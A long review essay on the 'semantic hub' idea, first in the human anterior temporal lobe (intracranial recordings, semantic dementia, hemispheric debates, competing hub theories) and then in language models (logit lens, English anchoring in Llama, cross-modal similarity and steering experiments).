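A functional MRI scanner takes two or three seconds to record one image of the brain, but a person can recognise a duck in a fraction of that time. Researchers need electrodes inside the skull to track brain activity that fast. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* (Rogers, Cox and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from eight people with epilepsy who were awaiting surgery. Each had 16 to 24 electrodes on the underside of the left temporal lobe, towards the front. The patients named line drawings of animals and objects while the electrodes measured voltage a thousand times a second.

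The researchers trained a classifier to tell animals from objects using a 50-millisecond window of the recording. They then moved the window forward by 10 milliseconds and trained another, repeating this until they had 160 classifiers for each person. They tested every classifier on every window. If the brain represents "animal" in the same way throughout, a classifier that works at 200 milliseconds should still work at 800.

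From about 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, the classifiers could distinguish animals from objects in the time window they were trained on. People began naming the drawing only at about 1,190 milliseconds. The early classifiers soon stopped working, and classifiers trained on later windows worked instead. Over roughly the first half second, each new classifier worked for longer than the ones before it, so the code was becoming more stable.

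The change was greatest towards the front of the lobe. Further back, the pattern stayed the same over time, with animals producing positive voltages towards the outer side and negative ones towards the inner side. Near the front, a positive voltage mostly indicated an animal at 200 milliseconds but an object by 800. A single electrode there therefore predicts poorly what the person is looking at, although all of them together predict it well.

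Rogers and his colleagues had predicted this from a hub-and-spoke network much like the 2004 one but with more layers. As the simulated hub settled, its activity followed a curved path, and classifiers trained on that activity succeeded and failed in the same overlapping sequence. The layers nearer the input kept a stable code, and the hub in a shallower version of the network did too.

This offers another reason scans miss the ATL, even with a good signal. If activity at one spot rises and then falls for animals, a scanner that averages over seconds may record no difference between animals and objects. The stable code further back remains detectable after averaging, which may be why so many studies find meaning there instead.

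A classifier can also give weight to an electrode that carries no information of its own but helps to cancel noise at other electrodes. Rogers and his colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the front electrodes, and the classifier worked just as well. They accept that voltage at the surface may partly reflect signals from elsewhere, and that "animal or object" is a very coarse distinction. The recordings show that patterns in the ATL distinguish concepts, but people saw only drawings, so the recordings don't show that these patterns carry over to words.

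### Into the temporal pole and back

The electrodes in that study barely reached the temporal pole. In *Uncovering the fast, directional signal flow through the human temporal pole*, Tiesinga, Platonov and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from 19 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had inserted thin probes into their brains, with some probes at the tip of the temporal lobe. The recordings covered the right side, where responses had been more common.

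The patients watched videos of a man or a woman handling an object. Each video began with a still image. In one task they judged whether the actor was male or female, and in the other, what the actor was doing. The researchers treated the first task as semantic because it requires categorizing a person.

The pole responded to the still image in the first task but not in the second, even though the images were the same. At the tip, 85% of the recording sites responded, compared with 57% in the ventrolateral part (just behind the tip, on the lower outer side) and 8% in the upper part. Responses in the tip and the ventrolateral part began after about 180 milliseconds and lasted only about 100 milliseconds.

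Tiesinga and his colleagues used Granger causality to find out which way signals travelled. This method tests whether past activity at one site helps to predict activity at another, beyond what the second site's own past predicts. Influence ran first from the ventrolateral part to the tip. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, which reviews these recordings, reports that this influence began about 40 milliseconds before the responses. The return influence, from the tip to the ventrolateral part, began about 12 milliseconds before the responses and was stronger.

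Tiesinga and his colleagues suggest that the ventrolateral part collects visual evidence about whether the actor is male or female. In their account, this evidence activates a category label at the tip, and the label then brings back the category's features. The label is a marker that ties the features together, not a word.

If they are right, the centre of the hub is at the tip. That conflicts with functional MRI studies, which consistently find the strongest responses further back. The peak Binney and his colleagues found is about 2 cm behind the tip region. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, whose authors include two members of Tiesinga's team, argues that scanners underestimate activity at the tip because its responses are brief and, if Rogers and his colleagues are right, changeable. It also considers whether the team drew the boundary in the wrong place. In two patients with a probe that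 crossed the boundary, responses remained strong well into the tip, which makes a simple mistake unlikely.

*Structural connectivity of cytoarchitectonically distinct human left temporal pole subregions* compares three areas of the temporal pole and reports that the ventrolateral area has the most widespread connections, reaching all four lobes of the brain. These connections do not settle whether this area is the hub. A hub might well have them, but in simulations by Jackson and colleagues the best hub was a deep one with few direct links to the outside, and a region with long connections to every lobe looks more like a stage on the way to such a hub.

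The evidence that the tip is the hub is still limited. The task used only vision, so the experiment did not show that the tip combines the senses. The timing of the forward and return signals comes from only four patients. Granger causality can make a shared input look like a direct influence, although the team tried to rule this out by accounting for other sites. Telling a man from a woman in a picture may also require little general knowledge. When the researchers covered the actor's face, the responses came later, so their timing depended at least partly on how quickly people could see the relevant features.

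### An EEG study that found no anterior temporal peak

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp, so researchers can use it with healthy people. In *GRASP*, Radman, Podmore and colleagues (2026) predicted from the hub-and-spoke theory that understanding would have its clearest effect over both ATLs. Thirteen people listened to definitions of body parts, foods and musical instruments, and pressed a key when they thought they knew the answer. In a quarter of the trials, invented words replaced all the content words, so there was nothing to guess.

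In the second or so before the key press, brain rhythms at about 15 cycles per second were weaker for meaningful definitions than for the invented words, in all 13 people and for all three categories. But the effect was strongest over the middle and back of the head, with some frontal involvement for foods, and had no peak over the ATLs.

The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the theory, because the method was unlikely to detect the effect even if the theory were true. Scalp electrodes pick up little from the underside of the ATL, which is deep and faces away from them. Radman and colleagues also had no brain scans of their participants, so they could only roughly estimate where the signals came from. The sentences with invented words kept their grammar, their intonation and small words such as "the", and people presumably tried to make sense of them. If the hub was working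 in both conditions, comparing the two would have hidden its activity.

The two conditions also differed in more than meaning, because people settled on an answer in one and gave up looking in the other. That decision may partly explain the weaker rhythms. The result therefore shows that this contrast does not reveal the hub in scalp recordings, but it is little evidence for or against the theory. The weak ATL result in the experiment with photographs and captions is a more serious challenge, since functional MRI can at least distinguish parts of the temporal lobe. Repeating that experiment with corrected scans would be a much fairer test.

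## One hub, two hemispheres, or no hub

Most researchers now accept that the ATLs contribute to general knowledge, but they disagree about what the ATLs contribute. Some think the left and right ATLs hold different kinds of knowledge. Others think that the ATLs store no concepts, that the hub is elsewhere, or that no hub is needed.

### Words on the left, faces on the right

Semantic dementia usually damages one ATL more than the other. Patients with more damage on the left tend to have most trouble with words, while those with more on the right may first notice that they no longer recognise faces. Julie Snowden and Guido Gainotti, who both documented this difference, doubt that a single amodal store could produce it. They favour an account in which the left ATL serves verbal knowledge and the right serves knowledge of what people and things look like.

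In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, Snowden's group saw the pattern again in 32 patients with semantic dementia. Twenty-four had more shrinkage on the left side of the brain, and their first problems were with language. The other eight had more damage on the right and early trouble with faces, but they also had language problems.

Teichmann and Nakamura (2026), in *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia*, point out that damage is confined to one ATL only in the earliest stages of the disease, so most patients cannot show what one ATL does alone. Patients who have had surgery on one ATL can, but their deficits are usually mild, whichever side the surgery was on. Someone who has lost almost all of one ATL often understands much more than someone with semantic dementia who has lost part of both, which is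 odd if the two ATLs form one hub.

Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to explain this in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (2013). They split the hub of the 2004 network into left and right halves, each connected to both the visual and the verbal layer. Units had 90% of the possible connections within each half but only 10% between the halves, because the brain has more connections within a hemisphere than between hemispheres. The left half had all the possible connections to the verbal layer and the right half about 80%.

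The researchers trained ten such networks on 48 items and then removed connections at random. They kept the total damage equal, for example by comparing a 30% loss on each side with a 60% loss on one side.

Damage to both halves of the network was much more harmful than damage to one. Even the complete loss of one half had a fairly small effect, especially if the network could retrain afterwards. But when each half lost 50% of its connections, the hub no longer represented similar things as similar. Damage to the left half impaired naming more than damage to the right, as it does in patients.

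A damaged half sends a distorted signal, but the signal is also weaker. If the other half is intact, its stronger signal dominates. If both halves are damaged, both signals are distorted and neither dominates. Schapiro and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a simpler network in which activity flows in one direction only. They measured how well the input that an object's name sends to the hub matches the input from its picture, where 1 is a perfect match. Let L and R be the shares of connections that survive on the left and right. If the match was perfect before the damage, their equations give an average match afterwards of:

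- match = (L² + R²) / (L + R)

Suppose half of all the connections are gone. If both sides lose equally, L and R are both 0.5 and the match falls to 0.5. If one side loses everything, L is 0, R is 1 and the match stays at 1. If one side loses only half its connections and the other loses none, the match is 0.83, so by this measure a partly working side does more harm than a missing one. The match does not translate directly into correct answers, but it shows why the location of the damage matters as well as its amount.

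The simulation also weakens one argument for specialised hemispheres. Both halves learned about the same objects, and a slightly better connection to speech on the left was enough to make naming worse after damage there. Poor naming after left-sided damage therefore need not mean that the left ATL stores verbal knowledge. But the two halves had equal connections to vision, so the network cannot explain why damage on the right affects faces more. Hub theorists need the graded hub to explain that, because its connections differ between the two sides as well as within each.

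Stimulation studies have produced evidence both for a single hub across the two hemispheres and for hemispheres with different roles. In earlier experiments, disrupting either ATL slowed judgements about both words and pictures. Teichmann and Nakamura describe a later experiment that used priming, in which people respond faster to something if they have just encountered something related. Priming depends less on deliberate reasoning than those judgements do. In that experiment, verbal meaning depended only on the left ATL, and the meaning of visual objects depended on the right ATL, with some verbal contribution from the left.

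A fair test would compare how quickly people with stable damage to only the left ATL answer equally hard questions about the same things in words and in pictures. If the hemispheres are specialised, these patients should be slow only with words. If the two ATLs form one hub, patients should be slow with both, though perhaps slower with words. Patients who have had one ATL removed take two to three times as long as healthy older people even on simple semantic tasks, so response times should reveal a deficit that accuracy misses.

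### A link between words and objects

The neurologist Marsel Mesulam first described primary progressive aphasia, a group of degenerative diseases that mainly affect language. He argues that the left ATL is part of a language network in the left hemisphere, and that patients who cannot recognise objects have damage to other networks. In his account, the left ATL links a word to what a person knows about the object, but the knowledge is stored elsewhere. Someone who lost this link could not name a kangaroo or understand the word, but would still know what a kangaroo is.

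This disagreement has affected how doctors classify patients. According to Teichmann and Nakamura, the older criteria for semantic dementia required patients to have lost both verbal and non-verbal knowledge. The current criteria instead define a "semantic variant" of primary progressive aphasia, in which the main loss is of word meaning. Researchers who recruit patients under the newer definition will find many whose main problem is with words, so the mix of symptoms among them is poor evidence for Mesulam's view.

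Snowden's 2019 study provides better evidence. Patients named 40 pictures and later matched the same 40 printed names to pictures. A neurologist who did not know their scores rated the shrinkage of 15 regions on each side of the brain. Among patients with semantic dementia, those with more shrinkage at the left temporal pole were worse at naming (a correlation of −0.56). The correlation with matching was weaker (−0.46) and just missed statistical significance.

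The patients' mistakes fitted this pattern. Some could not name a kangaroo but said "in Australia", so they evidently knew something about it. Such answers were more common in patients with more shrinkage at the left pole, while saying "I don't know" was more common in patients with more shrinkage in the left fusiform gyrus.

The study also included people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a related disease that mainly changes behaviour. The 15 of them who were worst at naming did about as badly as the semantic dementia group on both tests, yet had less damage at the left pole. Snowden and her colleagues conclude that the pole may not be essential to semantic memory. But some of these 15 may have failed for other reasons. One man named nine items correctly and then chose the wrong picture for each, which suggests he had trouble following the task.

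These results still allow for a hub lower in the ATL, since both scores were most strongly related to shrinkage at the front of the left fusiform gyrus (−0.65 for naming and −0.62 for matching). Even for the pole, the difference between −0.56 and −0.46 is small in a group of about 30. The matching test was also easy, and because it used words, it could not show whether patients understood objects without words.

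Hub theorists can point to the patients who fail to recognise sounds or who draw a duck with four legs. Mesulam can answer that these patients have damage on both sides of the brain, beyond the language network. The two accounts therefore differ most clearly on how people with damage only to the left ATL should perform on a demanding nonverbal task, such as choosing the right tool for an unfamiliar job. Mesulam's account predicts normal performance, and the hub theory predicts at least some slowing.

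### Several meeting points, or a different hub

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in 1989 that the brain combines information in many places, which he called convergence zones. In his theory, a zone records which sensory regions to reactivate together to recall a bell, for example, rather than storing a copy of what the bell looks or sounds like. Popham (2021) explains in *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain* that different zones combine different kinds of information, depending on anatomy and a person's experience. Damage to one zone should therefore impair some kinds of knowledge and spare others.

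Brain imaging has produced many candidates. Popham cites a review of more than 120 imaging studies that listed the angular gyrus, the middle temporal gyrus, the precuneus and parts of the frontal lobe, among others. The idea that the angular gyrus, which is in the parietal lobe near the temporal lobe, is central to knowledge of objects predates the hub-and-spoke theory. *Semantic retrieval during overt picture description* traces it to a 1965 proposal by Norman Geschwind. In a later experiment, the angular gyrus, the precuneus and the back of the middle temporal gyrus responded to the same categories in words and pictures.

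Hub theorists reply that counting active regions is biased against the ATL because most scans record it poorly. They add that some of the other regions handle semantic control.

A third possibility is that there are two hubs. On the dual hub account, the ATL handles category relations, such as mole and cat, and temporoparietal cortex handles associations, such as mole and earth. Teige, Cornelissen and colleagues tested this with MEG in *Dissociations in semantic cognition* (2019). The ATL responded more strongly to category relations, and the back of the middle temporal gyrus responded more strongly to associations. People did equally well on both, so a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain the result. But the middle temporal gyrus might respond more strongly because it helps retrieve associations stored elsewhere.

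In *Distinct roles for the anterior temporal lobe and angular gyrus*, Farahibozorg, Henson and colleagues (2022) compared the main candidates directly. They recorded MEG and EEG together while people read concrete and abstract words. Seventeen people judged whether each word was concrete. Another 18 told real words from invented ones in one task and watched for words of a particular kind, such as fruits, in another. The researchers combined the results so that no single task would determine the outcome.

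Of the cortical areas analysed, only the left ATL responded differently to the two kinds of word. It was more active for abstract words, from about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared until at least 450 milliseconds.

The researchers then used dynamic causal modelling, which tests how well different patterns of connection reproduce the recorded activity and penalises more complicated patterns. They compared 28 models of five left-hemisphere regions. One region, which recognises written words, supplied the input. The other four were possible hubs: the ATL, the angular gyrus with part of its neighbour, the middle temporal gyrus and the lower frontal lobe. In 16 models, the input went to one hub, which connected to the other three regions. The other 12 models had no such hub, and two of them sent the input to all four regions at once, as a theory of several convergence zones might suggest.

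Models with a single hub fitted best. The best hub was the ATL for the first 250 milliseconds and the angular gyrus for the first 450 milliseconds. Farahibozorg and colleagues suggest that the ATL starts the retrieval of meaning and that the angular gyrus later connects the result with other systems, such as episodic memory.

The longer period includes the shorter one, because the method has to start when the word appears. The move from one hub to the other is therefore inferred from two overlapping periods, and the result does not show that the ATL stops acting as a hub. The models also left out the spokes for sound, action and the appearance of objects. A "hub" here is a region that passes information from print to three other general-purpose regions, which is a narrower role than linking all the senses. Nobody tested models with two hubs, or with one hub feeding another.

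Studies of patients with lasting damage to the angular gyrus could help settle whether it is a hub. If it is, these patients should lose knowledge of particular things and fail on the same items whether they are presented as words, pictures or sounds, even with cues. If it mainly controls or connects knowledge, cues should help and the failures should change with the task. Existing evidence from stroke patients fits the second description better.

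### Direct links at the edge of vision

Supporters of the distributed-only view have to explain how people group a handbell with a doorbell if there is no hub. Gainotti has suggested that people do this through language, which would mean that they group the two because they use the same word for both. Snowden's group offers an explanation of semantic dementia that also doesn't require a hub. The abnormal growths typical of the disease are in the fibres that connect nerve cells, so patients may lose concepts because the damage disrupts connections over a wide area, even if no single region stored those concepts.

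Some of the best evidence for links outside the ATL comes from a 2021 study by Sara Popham and colleagues in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley. They scanned 11 people who watched two hours of silent film clips and listened to ten true stories from a radio programme. They described the content of both with the same set of 985 numbers, based on which words tend to occur near each other in a large collection of text. They then estimated, separately for films and stories, which kinds of content made each small volume of brain tissue more active, controlling for simpler features such as movement on the screen and the sounds of speech.

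The two maps met and matched at the front border of the visual cortex. Where a patch just behind the border responded to places in films, for instance, a patch just in front of it responded to places in stories. Quanta Magazine's *New Map of Meaning in the Brain Changes Ideas About Memory* describes a gradual change from pictures to words over a couple of centimetres of cortex. Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned* (2021) calls the result one contiguous map. The team settled on its method using five participants before analysing the other six, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from adjusting the analysis until it appeared.

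Popham infers that information passes directly from vision to language through many parallel channels along the border. If so, some of it bypasses the ATL, whereas the hub-and-spoke theory assumes that all of it goes through there. The scans did not trace any connections, so the inference rests on the general rule that neighbouring areas of cortex are more likely to be connected than distant ones. A hub that sends signals back to both the visual and language areas could also keep their maps aligned.

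The study also does not show that the brain can do without a hub. The scans had a poor signal in the ATL, and Popham accepts that they provide no evidence about the ATL either way. She thinks the direct links are closer to Damasio's convergence zones and would probably not be enough to give meaning to what people see. She suggests that the links join information from different senses while the ATL gives access to memory, so both theories could be right about different stages of understanding.

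Repeating the experiment in patients with early semantic dementia would help to separate the theories. If the maps at the border remained intact and matched, but patients could no longer tell which picture went with which story, the direct links would be insufficient for understanding. If patients could still match unfamiliar pictures to descriptions after severe damage to both ATLs, that would be strong evidence against the hub theory.

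### A hub for concrete things only

One proposal keeps a hub in the ATL but gives it a smaller role. Liuzzi, Meersmans and colleagues (2025), in *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, studied how patients organise word meanings. They chose 32 Dutch words that varied in concreteness and in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is. Ten patients with the semantic variant and 77 healthy people saw three words at a time and picked the two closest in meaning, 192 times in all. The researchers used these choices to draw a map for each group, with words of similar meaning close together.

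Among healthy people, a word's concreteness and valence both helped determine its position on the map. In the patients' map, valence still mattered but concreteness had no reliable effect. Individually, eight of the ten patients showed a significant effect of valence, and only one showed a significant effect of concreteness.

Liuzzi and colleagues propose that the ATL binds the concrete, sensory features of a word's meaning and connects them to the word, while other regions may process more abstract features such as valence. The researchers add that doctors may underestimate what patients understand, because the usual tests cover things that can be drawn.

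A conventional hub theorist could reply that the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant is broad, and that patients with semantic dementia keep broad distinctions longest. The theory also treats valence as a spoke, so some knowledge of it could survive damage to the hub. And most of the patients could still judge concreteness when asked directly. When the patients had to say which of two words was more concrete, their answers agreed with published ratings almost as well as healthy people's did (the average correlation was 0.45 for patients and 0.55 for healthy people), and the difference between the groups was not significant. The three patients who were clearly impaired were also the three worst at naming.

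Other findings do not fit a hub specialised for concrete things. In the MEG study, the left ATL was more active for abstract words, and stimulating its underside slowed a patient's judgements about both abstract and concrete words. Results from semantic dementia are mixed on whether abstract words survive better than concrete ones, and Popham notes that some studies find no advantage when the two kinds of word are equally common.

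This is hard to settle because many abstract words carry strong feelings. A better test would use familiar abstract words that evoke little emotion and no mental image. Patients could judge, for example, whether "decade" is closer in meaning to "century" or to "method". If the ATL binds only sensory features, patients should do nearly as well as healthy people. If it is a hub for all concepts, they should get worse as the disease advances, starting with the less familiar words.

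### How far the field agrees in 2026

Liuzzi and colleagues describe a consensus about the spokes and say the remaining question is whether further regions bind the sensory features together. Evidence from patients and brain stimulation still makes the ATL the strongest candidate for such a region. Researchers agree less about whether it has one centre for every kind of knowledge and how far its left and right sides differ.

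The graded hub has brought some of the positions closer. Teichmann and Nakamura use it to argue that losses of word meaning, object knowledge, and social and emotional knowledge are parts of one continuum. Patients start at different points, depending on where in the ATLs the disease begins, and become more alike as it spreads. In one series of 106 patients with the semantic variant or semantic dementia, 80% had abnormal deposits of the same protein, TDP-43. These deposits can begin mainly on the left or the right. This supports treating the conditions as one disease, but one disease can still damage regions that have different functions.

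Snowden's group views the same compromise less favourably, as one of a series of revisions to a theory that began with a single amodal hub. The more the theory allows subregions of the ATL to differ, the harder it is to distinguish a graded hub from a set of neighbouring convergence zones. As of May 2026, doctors also still disagreed about whether patients whose disease begins in the right temporal lobe have semantic dementia or a separate condition.

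## The semantic hub hypothesis for language models and its tests

The idea that language models have a semantic hub began with a finding about Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. Its training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models process other languages through English. They gave them several French words with their Chinese translations, then one more French word, such as "fleur", to translate. Although the prompt contained no English, when they converted hidden states from the later middle layers into words, they got "flower". The Chinese word replaced it only near the final layer.

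### Reading words from the middle of a model

The method they used is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A language model normally turns a hidden state into word probabilities only after its last layer. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has an output vector of the same length as the hidden state. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product, a score for that token. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps early, to a hidden state h from any layer:

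- score of token w = (output vector of w) · h
- probability of token w = e^(score of w) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

This can work because each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning across layers. Nostalgebraist warned that hidden states probably contain other information that the lens does not show.

In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, Wendler and colleagues got no sensible output from the first 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layers 41 to 70, and less probable in the last ten. Smaller versions showed the same pattern, as did the largest when it filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English versions became probable at about the same layer.

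Wendler and colleagues also measured token energy, which is how much of each hidden state lies in directions that affect the word scores, relative to a typical token's output vector. It stayed at about 20% through the English phase and rose to 30% as the model switched to Chinese. The lens therefore misses most of what a middle layer holds. They concluded that the model was working with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not translating into English and back.

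### Two inequalities

Wu and colleagues suspected that this was one case of something more general, and they presented their hypothesis at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It has two parts. The first concerns inputs of different types, such as Chinese and English text, or pictures and captions. Let M(x) be the hidden state that the model reaches after input x. Let y be an input of another type with the same meaning, and u an input of the same type as y with an unrelated meaning. Then, in the middle layers:

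- sim(M(x), M(y)) > sim(M(x), M(u))

A Chinese sentence should be more similar to its English translation than to some other English sentence.

The second part, anchoring, applies if one type of data dominated training. Suppose that x is the beginning of a Chinese text and the model learned mostly from English:

- sim(M(x), English next word) > sim(M(x), Chinese next word)

Even though the text is in Chinese, the hidden state should be closer to the output vector of the English word for what comes next than to that of the Chinese word.

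In the first inequality, "sim" is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A single cosine is hard to interpret because a model's hidden states often point in broadly similar directions whatever the input. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the average cosine for pairs that do not match. For example, if a sentence had a cosine of 0.80 with its translation and an average of 0.72 with other sentences, the difference would be 0.08. In the second inequality, "sim" is the dot product alone, so the test is to check which word the logit lens makes more probable.

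Their example of anchoring is a Chinese prefix that means "This paper is so hard to", followed by the Chinese word for "write", *xiě*. They tested Llama-3, which has 32 layers, on 1,000 prefixes from Chinese Wikipedia, and the averages show how the probabilities typically change from layer to layer for such a prefix. In the early layers, the lens gives neither "write" nor *xiě* more probability than chance. After layer 17, it gives "write" a much higher probability than *xiě*. At about layer 31, *xiě* becomes more probable, and the model continues the text in Chinese.

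### Translations, sums and programs

Wu and colleagues tested the first inequality on languages using 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They ran the sentences through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mixture. In all four, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

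They then used the lens on 10,000 sentences to estimate which language each layer was closest to. With Chinese input, the Llama models were closest to English until the final layers. Baichuan-2 did the reverse, staying close to Chinese while it processed English. This is good evidence that the anchor depends on training, not on anything about English itself.

In BLOOM's middle layers, the logit lens mostly gave meaningless symbols rather than words in any clear language. A model with balanced training may have no anchor language, or the symbols may reflect a fault of the method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions from BLOOM.

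For arithmetic, they compared sums in digits with sums in words. "5+3" was more similar to "five plus three" than to other sums, as expected, since the model learns similar vectors for "5" and "five". It was also more similar to "two plus six" than to sums with a different answer, although the two share no numbers. The evidence for anchoring was weaker. The second inequality requires the English word to be more probable than the digit, but when Llama-3 had to supply a missing number, the two were about equally probable until layer 25, after which the digit was more probable.

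Programs rarely have an exact English equivalent, so for code the researchers tested only anchoring. They examined 6,923 commas that separate items in Python lists such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]. At these commas, the lens gave "and" a higher probability in Llama-2's middle layers than "or" or "not", as if the list were an English sentence. They also examined 540 arguments, the values that a programmer gives to a function. In range(1, 10), the first argument is 1, and the function's definition names it "start". Until the final layers, the hidden state just before an argument was usually closer to the argument's name than to its value.

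A model could represent inputs that share words similarly without representing their meaning. Wu and colleagues addressed this most carefully in a test that paired English sentences with logical formulas. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" identifies the seller, the recipient and the item sold. In 2,233 cases, they swapped the two names in the formula, which changes its meaning but not its words. The sentences' representations were still more similar to those of the correct formulas than to those of the swapped ones, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

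### Pictures and sounds

For images, they ran 1,000 photographs and their captions through LLaVA (the adapter model) and Chameleon (the jointly trained one). In both models, a photograph was more similar to its own caption than to other captions. Neither model's training directly rewarded this similarity.

The lens gave more mixed results. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images, 2,304 patches in all. At the best layers, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the right colour for a little over 20% of patches. That is far above chance, but most patches were still closest to some other word. On real photographs, LLaVA's patches matched the names of the objects they showed much better than random names. Chameleon's did so in only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chameleon was trained jointly on text and images, whereas LLaVA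 learned language before pictures, which may partly explain LLaVA's closer match.

SALMONN, a model for audio and text, gave results like LLaVA's. Across 1,000 ten-second clips, the hidden states for a sound were more similar to its label, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels.

### Changing the hidden states

These similarities could be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To find out, Wu and colleagues steered the models by changing their hidden states with vectors taken from English words, then checked whether the output changed in line with the words' meanings.

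| Input | Model | Change to the hidden states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 openings of texts in Spanish and 1,000 in Chinese | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | Sentiment shifted about as well as with Spanish or Chinese words |
| 846 additions, such as 4=1+3 | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Added the difference between two number words | Up to more than 90% changed as intended, for example to 4=1+2+1 |
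| 159 Python calls of the form range(end) | Llama-2 | Added "start" minus "end" | Up to 67% became range(0, end) |
| 48 cases with two-colour images | Chameleon | Replaced the states for one colour with a vector for another | Above 80% correct at the best layers |
| 1,000 animal sounds | SALMONN | Added another animal's name minus the real one's | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" moved towards the added animal |

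In the sentiment test, English words sometimes worked better than words in the language of the text. When the researchers tried to make Llama-2's Spanish more negative, the Spanish words "Malo" and "Bueno" barely changed the average sentiment score, from 0.144 to 0.143, while "Bad" and "Good" lowered it to 0.097. The text remained almost as fluent. The researchers took the vectors for these words from hidden states in layer 17 rather than from the words' output vectors, because the difference between "good" and "bad" may be much the same in both languages' output vectors even if the model has no shared space in its middle layers.

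The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than its percentage suggests. Wu and colleagues treat the extra "+1" as a sign that steering changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", those characters are part of its input, and any model that can add would need "+1" to make the equation true. They also intervened at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2. Both models have 32 layers, so the result provides little evidence about a hub in the middle layers.

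The image test needed a control, because inserting a vector for "green" might make the model more likely to answer "green" regardless of what it represents about the picture. The researchers therefore used images with two colours, such as red and blue, changed the states only at the red patches, and asked for both colours. If the vector made "green" more likely in general, it should also have disrupted the answer about the blue part, so they counted a case as a success only if the model named both green and blue.

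This rules out a bias that affects the whole answer, but the model might still have processed "green" at those patches much as it would process a word in a sentence. Wu and colleagues reply that Chameleon was never trained on such a mixture, and that their vector stayed the same from layer to layer, whereas an ordinary word's hidden state changes. The test is also very simple. It used only four colours because Chameleon could not reliably recognise others, and even without steering the model failed harder questions, such as which country's flag had the two colours.

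The animal test avoids this problem because the answer is "yes" or "no", not the word the researchers inserted. To answer correctly for the new animal, the model has to use stored information about that animal. This is the paper's best evidence that the model uses the same knowledge for English words and another kind of input.

### Languages in newer models

Later work mostly confirms that models represent translations similarly. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reviews this evidence. It adds that the similarity is greater between closely related languages and that models also keep information specific to each language. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They also found evidence of concepts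 that belong to no particular language.

The anchor varies more. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27b and Aya-23-35B. Gemma, the least multilingual of the three, went through English most, and Aya, which had more multilingual training, did so less. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the start of models' written reasoning. Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Swallow produced many Chinese tokens in their inner layers, while CAT-Thinking produced mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on. Wu and colleagues expected the anchor to be whatever dominated training, so these differences fit their hypothesis but not the popular summary that language models think in English.

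There may also be more than one default. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied prompts that led from English to other languages. When the target was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the combined probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Text in the Latin alphabet generally became more probable from layer 16, but Cyrillic and Chinese characters only from layer 24. The paper interprets this as an early default to English and other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet. Activation patching gave the same order, so the order is not just an artifact of the lens. These prompts are a weaker test of an English default than Wendler's French and Chinese ones because they began in English.

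All of these tests require access to hidden states, so they cover open models and cannot settle what happens inside closed ones.

### Better lenses for images

The logit lens is particularly unsuited to pictures. It can produce only single tokens from the vocabulary, and it compares every layer with the model's output vectors. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image patches in late layers produced commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, the same patches produced "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

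In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image patches with words in context. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the hidden states for the words. For each patch, they looked up the most similar stored states. A patch showing a tall building, for example, matched "stories" in the phrase "building with many stories", where the context shows that the word means floors. An AI judge, which agreed fairly well with human raters, decided whether any of the top five words fitted the patch. Across 15 models and all layers, it accepted 68% of patches with this method and only 24% with the logit lens. The low score for plain colours in LLaVA may therefore be due more to the limits of the logit lens than to the model itself.

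They also found that image patches matched text from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, as soon as the patches entered the language model. In nine of the 15 models, the researchers had trained only the adapter and left the language model unchanged, so the adapter must have learned to map pictures to representations like those that text reaches only after several layers. The six ready-made models behaved similarly. Even pictures encoded by DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, had neighbours that made sense.

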